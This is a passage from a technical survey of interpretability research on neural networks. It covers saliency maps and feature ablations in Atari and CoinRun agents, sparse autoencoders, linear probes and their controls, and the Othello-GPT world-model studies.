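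But the agents also played differently. The evolved agents dived to the bottom and shot until their oxygen ran out, while the Ape-X agent used a more sophisticated strategy and saw different screens. The missing submarine unit could be due to the algorithm or to how the agents played. A2C would help separate these explanations, because it learned by gradients but settled on the same poor strategy as the evolved agents. Comparisons of classifiers trained on the same photographs don't have this problem. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering networks, describes training dynamics as a particularly difficult issue for agents.

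### Saliency maps and the stories they invite

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect an output, usually by taking the gradient of that output with respect to each pixel. Zahavy and colleagues used such maps to explain why their Seaquest agent was bad at rescuing divers. In one frame the map highlighted a diver that the agent was shooting at, in another it highlighted both a diver and an enemy, and in a third it did not highlight the diver. They concluded that the agent sometimes mistook divers for enemies.

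That may be right, but three frames aren't enough to establish it. A gradient measures how the value would change if a pixel changed slightly. It doesn't show how the network represents the highlighted object, and a person who already knows the rules of Seaquest can think of a plausible explanation for almost any pattern.

In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers used saliency maps for agents and found that explanations based on them were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They then tested some of these explanations by directly changing the state of Atari games and watching what happened. They concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for supporting them.

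In the Seaquest and Breakout work, the maps also highlighted the digits of the score, and Zahavy and colleagues suspected that agents relied on them. This reliance could explain why Breakout agents did badly on the second screen of bricks, which differs from the first only in the score. They proposed testing for it by training an agent that can't see the score. One could also change the digits during play and check whether the agent gets worse.

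### Object features in CoinRun

The most thorough study of an agent's units was published in 2020 by a team that included some of the curve-detector researchers. The study used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs to the right, avoids enemies and rotating buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, so the value function estimates the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time it will take.

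The network had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. It trained for about 2 billion steps with PPO, a policy-gradient method that also trains a value function. It had no labels for coins or buzzsaws and, unlike AlphaZero, no search to supply better moves, so it is a fairly clean test of what reward alone can produce.

The researchers first looked for groups of units that were active together. They put a layer's activations in a matrix X, with a row for every position in every sampled screen and a column for every unit. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate X by a product WH of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of H is a direction in the layer's activations, and W records how strongly each direction is present at each position. To label a direction, they looked at the image patches where it was strongest.

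In the third convolutional layer, many of these directions tracked objects or parts of objects, including coins, buzzsaws, the ends of platforms and the corners of boxes. Most directions consisted almost entirely of one unit. A few responded to unrelated things. The coin feature, for instance, also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the screen, where the game displays the player's speed. One unit can represent both without ambiguity because coins never appear in that corner.

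Activations alone don't show whether a feature matters to the agent. The researchers therefore calculated how much each activation contributed to the value estimate. Let A(x) be the layer's activations for screen x, and let F compute the value from them, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The contribution of each activation is the corresponding entry of

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The integral averages the gradient while all activations grow together from zero to their actual level. The entries add up exactly to V(x) − F(0), so this method, called integrated gradients, divides the whole value estimate (above its level for a silent layer) among the units and positions. Factorising these contributions instead of the raw activations picked out the more important features.

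Coins usually raised the value and enemies usually lowered it. In one hand-picked example screen, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total contribution. The method also explained some mistakes. At one moment the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw.

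Some contributions did not make sense. The buzzsaw feature, for example, sometimes had a positive contribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. The researchers' best guess was that this happens because some things always occur together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of a level. If the end should add 2% to the value, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with almost the same result.

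Other layers were much harder to interpret. The earliest seemed to detect memorised arrangements of colour, and the later ones mixed combinations of objects. The object features were concentrated in one layer partly because the researchers had reduced the network from twelve convolutional layers to five to make it easier to understand. With twelve, the features were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones.

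### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The researchers then tested their labels by editing the weights. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that no later layer could receive the buzzsaw feature. They did the same for enemies moving left and ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

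| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and barely changed the rate of other failures. This shows that the agent uses the feature, and it is the same kind of evidence that Bau and colleagues obtained by removing the snow units from a scene classifier. The edit also answers the objection to saliency maps, because the feature's label led to a specific prediction that could have been wrong. The smaller rise in failures from enemies moving right, in the third row, may be because enemies change direction.

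In the last row, where buzzsaws were truly invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit therefore produced only about 40% of the full effect, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in other ways. Repeating the procedure raised the effect to about 50%, but the researchers could not go further without damaging the agent's other abilities.

### The diversity hypothesis

The readable features in CoinRun represented objects, whose arrangement the game randomises. Visual patterns and rules change little between game levels, and the researchers could not read the features for either. They proposed that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of description, such as objects or rules, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. Without this diversity, a network can memorise instead of learning features that apply to new cases. They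 did not expect diversity always to be enough, since a feature must also be relevant to the task.

To test this, they trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each size. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature kept responding to the same objects and whether its contribution to the value made sense. The last column below averages the ratings over both researchers and both agents.

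| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents had the same reward and architecture, and all completed more than 99% of their training levels, but success on the training task did not by itself produce readable object features. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end of the level, and its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

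The ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters did not see the number of training levels but could partly guess it, because agents that memorise have smoother value curves. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces some selection bias. The researchers called the process subjective and considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

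Another problem with the scoring is that it partly measured whether the agent had memorised levels. A feature lost marks if it made background objects matter to the value, and an agent that memorises levels will use the background as a landmark. Some correlation with performance on new levels was therefore to be expected. A stricter test would ask people to predict a feature's activation on new screens, as Borowski and colleagues did for photographs, whether or not the feature suits the task.

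A later experiment bears indirectly on the hypothesis. Researchers trained agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still ran through the levels competently but ignored the coin. Although the training levels varied, the coin was always at the end, so the agents had no reason to treat the two separately. The coin feature calls for similar caution, because a unit can respond to coins and raise the value estimate without making the agent seek coins, and none of the 2020 edits targeted that feature.

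The other work trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward and examined them with similar tools. The networks had low error on test data, but they did not represent the relevant features adequately and badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar situations. The tools also did not show clearly what the networks were computing. These networks were trained by supervised learning, so the problem is not specific to agents, and low test error again did not guarantee good features.

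### Why optimised pictures failed

Feature visualisation, which builds an image to activate a unit, works well on classifiers trained on photographs, but it produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer of the CoinRun agent. The researchers tried stronger and weaker shifts of the image, penalties on extreme colours, and combinations of units. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated graphics and with noise added to the screen. None of these changes noticeably improved the images.

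They attribute this to how little visual ability CoinRun requires. An agent can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels that never occurs elsewhere in the game. This shortcut works reliably on real game screens, but gradient ascent searches all possible images, and many meaningless ones contain the same few pixels. A photograph classifier can't rely so heavily on fixed arrangements, since a dog's face rarely produces the same pixels twice.

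This fits what Such and colleagues found on Atari, where the method worked only occasionally. For Rainbow, another descendant of DQN, an image optimised for one output in Seaquest showed something like submarines and the seabed, while images for the plain DQN's outputs were not readable. One of Rainbow's hidden units in Freeway seemed to capture the lanes of the road. The failure with random graphics counts somewhat against the diversity hypothesis, or at least a simple version of it. The researchers suggested that diversity may help only when the task forces the network to deal with it.

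So an object label means less in CoinRun than in a classifier. The edits show that the agent uses its buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, but the feature may detect little more than a few distinctive pixels. There is no reason to expect it to respond to a buzzsaw drawn in another style.

### Sparse autoencoders in agents

More recent work has applied sparse autoencoders, already used on language models, to agents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, a project from a research programme for school students, DuPlessie trained one on the last hidden layer of a small DQN that plays Ms. Pacman. The autoencoder rewrites the layer's 512 activations as 2,048 features, keeps the 50 strongest for each screen and sets the others to zero. Because the layer feeds directly into the output, each feature has a fixed effect on the nine actions, scaled by its activation.

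One feature was active on 1.05% of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the maze. It favoured continuing or turning up over turning back, which makes sense in the game. Another was active on 2.39% of frames, whenever the player was losing the last life, regardless of location. DuPlessie argues that this concept didn't benefit the agent in training, since the game ignores all actions at that point. The feature can't improve the agent's choice of action, but it probably helps predict future reward, which is what a DQN is trained to do. After the last life, the correct prediction is zero. Zahavy and colleagues had also found that final states clustered in one region of their maps.

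About 80% of the 2,048 features never became active in 1,000 test games. If 50 features are active at a time and only about 410 are in use, each is active on roughly 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. Many of the features in use must be this dense, so we can learn little about the rest from two well-chosen examples. *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) continued with the same small model, so it remains unclear whether the method works better on stronger agents.

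*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces hand-picked examples with a score. The agents play the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a player must work out which pieces belong in which buckets. For feature j and concept c, the score is P(c = 1 | z_j > 0), the share of decisions with feature j active in which concept c is present. This is easier to check than a verbal description. But several of the concepts, such as the chosen shape and the chosen bucket, describe the agent's own move, and the autoencoder was trained partly to predict the agent's scores for its possible moves. Features that match those concepts are therefore expected, and they are weaker evidence that the agent represents the hidden rule.

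Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same method to language models learning to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. They found features for role-playing, switching languages and bugs in the game environment. Their autoencoders were trained beforehand, so the study is weaker evidence of what reward teaches a network. The features describe how behaviour changed during training, but the reward did not necessarily create them. Some features that looked helpful also proved counterproductive for the people who used them.

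*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies an autoencoder to a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. It assumes that such a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit must mix several. But in the CoinRun agent's third layer, which has only 32 units, most of the useful directions were close to single units. The assumption may well hold for a large robot policy, but it needs testing for small game-playing agents, for instance by comparing an autoencoder's features with the layer's own units on the same prediction task.

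## Reading information out of supervised networks with probes

A layer can spread information over many units, so inspecting them one at a time may miss it. A probe instead uses all of the layer's activations at once to predict a property.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They hold a network's weights fixed, run a set of inputs through it, and record one layer's activations h along with the correct answer y for each input. Then they fit

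p(y|h) = softmax(Wh + b).

W has a row of weights for each possible answer, b adds a constant to each score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting changes only W and b, so it leaves the network unchanged. Because the fitting problem is convex, the probe can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Researchers then score the probe on inputs it was not fitted to and repeat the procedure for other layers.

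In these experiments y was the class that the network had learned to predict. In ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier made of 16 blocks of layers, a probe after the first block misclassified 94% of validation images. The error fell at almost every block, to 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It also fell steadily in Inception v3, another large classifier. Because the output layer is linear, training requires the classes to be linearly separable only in the last hidden layer, so the gradual improvement before that is a by-product.

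Some of the improvement may come from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. The number of inputs can't explain all of the improvement, because the error still fell from 77% to 51% across blocks 8 to 13, which all have 1,024 channels.

Probes can also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the network's accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer digit classifier with a connection that bypassed the first half of the layers. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

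### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

These results seem to conflict with a basic theorem. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so it can't contain anything about the class that the previous layer lacked. If I(y;h) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that h reveals about y, then

I(y;h_(k+1)) ≤ I(y;h_k).

The pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the class as any hidden layer, yet probes do better on later layers.

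A hidden layer can lose information about its input and still make a property easier for a linear probe to read. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each either −1 or 1, and the property is whether they are equal. No linear classifier on the inputs gets all four cases right. But suppose a hidden layer has the units max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is 2 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on this layer can classify all four cases correctly. The layer has lost information because (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both set its two units to 0.

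A linear probe measures how much of a layer's information a linear function can extract. This is a sensible measure for a neural network, where the next layer also begins with a linear function. A more powerful probe can give weaker evidence because, with enough data, a large network used as a probe could compute almost anything that the input determines, and its success would be little evidence about the layer.

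### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw input. If it does as well there, the network may have contributed nothing. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applied this test to published findings about language models, including a well-known claim that Llama-2 represents where places are. Short letter sequences from the names of places around the world were enough to predict 61% of the variance in their coordinates. Probes on the largest model's activations had predicted 91%, so the model does add a good deal. For places in New York City, letters predicted 33% and activations 36%, a difference within the margin of error. Many of those names contain a borough or a number, which may be all that the probe used.

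A second control is to probe the network before training. In Alain and Bengio's smaller digit classifier, random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe accuracy of 98% after training would therefore not be evidence of learned features.

Researchers can also train probes on random labels. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new examples, and a probe's score on the training examples shows how much it can memorise. Testing on new data normally guards against memorising, but it is not enough for text, because the same words occur in the training and test sentences.

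Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for this. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They call accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was barely more accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but it was far better at memorising and scored 92.8% on the control, which reduced its selectivity to 4.5 points.

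*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises probes that need a lot of data or parameters to succeed, and it doesn't require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity first.

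### An untrained network that scores 96.3%

ELMo has two LSTM layers, which process a sentence word by word and carry information forward. Hewitt and Liang compared them with LSTM layers that had random weights. Both received the same trained word vectors. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes, in per cent.

| Layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
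| ELMo, first | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The untrained layers scored only 0.3 points below the second layer's 96.6%, so that score is not strong evidence on its own that the second layer has learned grammar. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise the word is right most of the time.

The control column suggests that training changed the layers, and Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed this more directly in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* by giving the probes less data. With all the labelled sentences, their best language model was about 3 points ahead of an untrained network. With 1% of the sentences, the language model lost only 2 points, while the untrained network did worse than assigning each word its most common label. They also found that probes could identify neighbouring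 words better from the untrained network than from any trained one. A probe on random layers can memorise combinations of words when it has plenty of data, whereas a trained layer makes the part of speech easy to extract.

### Which layers encode which properties

Researchers have used probe scores to work out the order in which a language model processes a sentence. The best-known example is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), by Tenney, Das and Pavlick. They found information about parts of speech in the earliest layers of the language model BERT, followed by sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Older, hand-designed language software used a similar sequence of steps.

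Hewitt and Liang's results show that such an ordering can change with the measure used. Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for identifying parts of speech. The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher, but this may be because a probe can recognise individual words more easily from that layer. By selectivity, the second layer is ahead by 5.4 points. The first layer's advantage is more believable on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. A simple probe scored 89.7% on the first layer and 84.5% on the second, with almost equal selectivity. The same doubt applies to the ordering in BERT wherever the differences between layers are small.

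### A network that predicts Othello moves

None of these results shows that a network uses what a probe decodes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network does, using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips all opposing discs that lie in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times.

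The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of moves such as "C4, E3", with no information about the rules or even about which squares are adjacent. This is supervised learning even though the subject is a game, because the network has a target after every move and gets no reward for winning. AlphaZero, from which researchers have also decoded chess concepts, is trained to win. On new games, Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error on unseen games was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

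They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The table gives the lowest error for any layer, in per cent. The championship network learned from about 112,000 games between human players.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
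| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Training the network hardly improved the linear probes' results, but it greatly improved the nonlinear probes' results. The chapter on this experiment in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Nonlinear probes got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this.

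Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed the objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used a linear probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. This raised the probe's accuracy in predicting the board from 75.0% to 99.6%.

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn. As in the example with two inputs, its colour depends on whether two facts match, and a linear function can't compute that even when the layer encodes both facts. Describing discs as "mine" or "theirs" suits the network because the rules are the same for both players. A failed linear probe may therefore only mean that the researcher chose a description the network doesn't use.

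Their untrained baseline is hard to interpret because its reported accuracy, 34 to 37%, is worse than always answering "empty" and far below the 73% implied by Li and colleagues' figures. Garg's comparison is more informative. An ordinary classifier given only who placed each disc and when, ignoring all flips, predicts the "mine or theirs" board with 81% accuracy. A linear probe on Othello-GPT reaches 99%, closing about 92% of the gap between the classifier and a perfect score. For black and white, the classifier reaches 80% and a linear probe only 74%, so the probe's success there is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

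### Editing the decoded board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed it. They chose a square and an altered board B′ in which only that square was different. Keeping all weights fixed, they repeatedly changed the activations x by

x ← x − α ∇_x L(p(x), B′),

where p(x) is the probe's prediction, L its cross-entropy loss, and α the step size. This moves the activations until the probe reports the altered board. They made the change at the latest move, in the fourth layer and every layer after it, because later layers can otherwise restore the old board from information that the edit didn't reach.

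If N moves are legal on the altered board, the network's N most likely moves should be exactly those. The researchers counted as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that can't arise in any legal game. The network had never encountered these boards in training, but its predictions still followed the rules, with the average falling from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

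Nanda and colleagues got the same effect without gradient descent. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a fixed multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. So Othello-GPT's predictions depend on the board state in its activations in the way the rules require, whereas Ravichander and colleagues decoded verb tense from models that didn't need it. Researchers have since made similar edits to the plans of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

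However, the network doesn't rely only on the board to choose moves. From about the middle of a game, all the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. By then most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. Edits to the board still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in this part of the game, so the network seems to combine several methods.

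### Is it a world model?

Many people say Othello-GPT has a "world model", but they mean different things by the term. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed a definition that experiments can test. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must recover some state of the world from the hidden layer. The world model counts as learned if no equally simple function recovers that state from the input, and as emergent if none recovers it from the output. It is causal if the network's output depends on it. The definition doesn't require the network to simulate what would happen next.

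Othello-GPT seems to meet this definition, because Garg's classifier could not reconstruct the flips from a summary of the moves, many different boards allow the same legal moves, and the edits changed the output as predicted. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board and represent it with very similar features, and they called this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies had provided.

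In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. They trained several kinds of network on Othello games, gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, and trained each network further on a small sample of these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that have reached the same board. On this measure, their transformer scored 0.703, while one that had not been trained on Othello scored 0.708. On a second measure, whether different boards get different answers, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843. The trained networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

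The board is decodable and used, but this experiment suggests that it isn't very reusable. But the networks' first choice of move was legal only about 90% of the time, so they may have represented the board less well than Othello-GPT, which almost never chose an illegal move. Random labels are also an odd task, because knowing the board helps only when the same board comes up again. On the other hand, the networks that did better on these measures also learned more natural tasks better, such as judging which colour has more discs.

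Another test is whether the network's moves fit the decoded board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares three sets at every move: the legal moves, the moves that would be legal on the decoded board, and the moves to which the network gives more than a minimum probability. It measures the overlap between each pair of sets with intersection over union, as Network Dissection does. This can reveal a network whose decoded board is right but whose moves don't follow from it, which a probe's accuracy alone would not show.

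Much of the disagreement disappears if having a world model is a matter of degree. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often do contain internal models that track real regularities, but that these tend to be loosely unified collections of locally reliable pieces. Vafa and colleagues found an extreme case in a transformer trained on simulated planets. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variance. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, none of them Newton's.

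## Reading information out of reward-trained agents with probes

In 2016 Shelhamer and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games with A3C, a policy-gradient method that also trains a value output. They then tested how useful each agent's last hidden layer was for other tasks. They froze the network, attached a decoder to this layer, which feeds the policy and value outputs, and trained only the decoder. The tasks were to classify a reward as positive, negative or zero, to find the one frame in a short sequence that came from another moment, and to infer which actions the agent had taken between frames. The table gives the decoder's score as a percentage of the score of a network trained in full on the same task.

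| Task | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the reward | 99 | 63 | 67 | 29 | 25 | 44 |
| Misplaced frame | 91 | 33 | 43 | 38 | 42 | 117 |
| Actions taken | 56 | 62 | 58 | 69 | 62 | 81 |

The frozen features lost more than 30% in 14 of the 18 cases. Scores fell further when the researchers used frames from random play instead of the trained agent's. They concluded that the representation was closely, and perhaps narrowly, tuned to the rewarded task.

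These percentages make it hard to see how close some decoders came to chance accuracy. Picking the misplaced frame at random gives 25% accuracy, and whole networks trained on frames from random play reached 90% or more in five of the games. If they did about as well on the trained agents' frames, the 33% for Q\*bert corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 31%. The action task is harder to interpret, because even training the whole network achieved little there (17.5% on random play in Q\*bert, against 16.7% for guessing). The percentages also compare the decoders only with whole networks trained on the same task, so they don't show whether the agents' features were better or worse than an untrained network's.

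### An agent without its outputs

Another result in the same work seems to support the opposite conclusion. Shelhamer and colleagues destroyed a trained agent's policy and value outputs, kept its hidden layers, and let it learn the game again. It recovered its policy far faster than it had first learned it. Because the new outputs started from random behaviour, the agent had to explore again, so the time it saved must have come from the hidden layers.

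Both results can be true because a layer can contain what a policy needs and little else. Suppose the last layer of an agent in a paddle game encodes only whether the ball will land to the left or the right. A new output can quickly learn to move the paddle from that, but a decoder trained to predict the score or the number of remaining bricks will fail. The stripped agent also had an advantage, because it had already played well with a simple readout of this layer before its output weights were deleted. Nothing guaranteed that a simple readout would be enough for the decoders' tasks.

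In the first experiment, only the decoder learned, but all the weights could change when the stripped agent relearned its game. The agent's quick recovery therefore shows that its hidden layers were a good starting point, but not that they would have been good enough if frozen.

### Labels from the console's memory

To probe an agent for the position of a ball or an enemy, researchers need the true position in every frame. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) took it from the 128 bytes of memory in which an Atari console keeps the state of a game. They worked out which byte held which variable from annotated program code that hobbyists had published for many games. They labelled 308 variables in 22 games, including the positions of players, enemies and missiles, the score, and the number of lives left. They then trained a linear probe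 to predict each variable's exact value, out of 256 possible values, from a frozen layer. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

Most of the networks in this study learned without reward, by reconstructing or predicting frames or by matching consecutive ones. Only one set, reported in an appendix, came from agents trained by reward, using PPO over 50 million frames. These networks scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.11 for always giving the most common answer and 0.38 for an untrained network. The best network trained without rewards or labels reached 0.62, and networks trained on the labels reached 0.78.

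So on average the agents' features were worse than the random features of an untrained network. They scored below the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games and level with it in one. The table shows some of the games.

| Game | Agent's average game score | Probe on untrained network | Probe on agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Private Eye | −10 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
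| Venture | 0 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Seaquest | 1,620 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Boxing | 93 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Pong | 21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Tennis | −4 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

Part of this deficit comes from agents that hardly learned to play. They scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Pitfall, and below zero in Private Eye. If the reward is always zero, the correct value estimate is also always zero, and the easiest way for a network to produce it is to output zero whatever is on the screen. That may be why training did so much damage in these games. Without these four games, the agents average 0.29 and the untrained networks 0.35, which roughly halves the gap.

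Bad play doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The Pong agent won every point, yet a probe could recover almost nothing from its features. However, the scoring penalizes a probe as much for placing the paddle one pixel off as for placing it at the other end of the screen, and an agent can win at Pong without representing the paddle's exact position. The opposite happened in Tennis, where the agent usually lost but its features beat even those of the network trained on the labels. This large, unexplained outlier is a good reason to treat the results as preliminary, as Anand and colleagues did.

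Supervised networks also lose information that their task doesn't need, as Hermann and Lampinen showed with image networks. An Atari agent chooses among at most 18 actions and estimates one value, so its training may require less information than learning to name 1,000 kinds of object. Both Atari studies also probed only the last hidden layer, where a network is most likely to have discarded information that its output doesn't need.

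### Tasks that require memory

If networks keep the information their task needs, we should be able to decode more from agents with more demanding tasks. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III. Two teams of two run through a randomly generated maze or landscape and try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Each agent sees only its own view, so it has to remember what is happening elsewhere. The best agents won more often than strong human players.

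The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 facts. For each fact, they fitted a linear probe to the agent's recurrent state, which carries information from one step to the next. They used 4.5 million game situations and tested each probe on games that were not used to fit it. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a situation where the answer is yes above one where it is no, so guessing gives 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on the best agent and 70% on an agent of simpler design that had trained against copies of itself. Facts about the past were particularly easy to decode.

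The team ran the same probes on an untrained agent and on agents at several stages of training. More facts became decodable as training went on. Those about the agent's own base came first, then those about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later those about the teammate and about tagging opponents. The encoding of some facts also became more concentrated. After 45,000 games the whole layer encoded whether the teammate had the flag, but by about 200,000 games a single unit did so almost perfectly. The final agent had four such units for different facts, and the simpler agent had two.

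Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that these concepts emerged "purely through RL-based training". That is true in that no one labelled the facts for the agents, but the training signal was much richer than a result at the end of each game. Agents of the simpler design that received only the final result learned nothing. The successful agents were rewarded for 13 kinds of event, including the agent, its teammate or an opponent picking up, capturing or returning a flag, and an evolutionary process adjusted how much each event was worth. Two additional losses shaped the hidden layers, one for predicting rewards and one for learning to control how the pixels change. Given these rewards, and because flag status also appears on the player's screen, it is not surprising that the agents encoded who had the flag.

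*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to reach a point given as a distance and direction from the start. The agents sensed only their own movement, and they consisted of ordinary fully connected and recurrent layers, with no component designed for maps. They still reached the goal about 95% of the time in buildings they had never entered. They followed walls, detected collisions, took shortcuts, and drew on about 1,000 steps of past experience.

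The researchers found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memory, along with units that detected collisions. The input alone can't easily explain the maps, because a reading of the agent's latest movement contains nothing about the shape of a room. The agent has to build up the layout over many steps of moving and bumping into things. The agents learned maps from reward because they needed them to find their way. These maps contained only part of what a full map would and depended on the task, which agrees with the Atari results.

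### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

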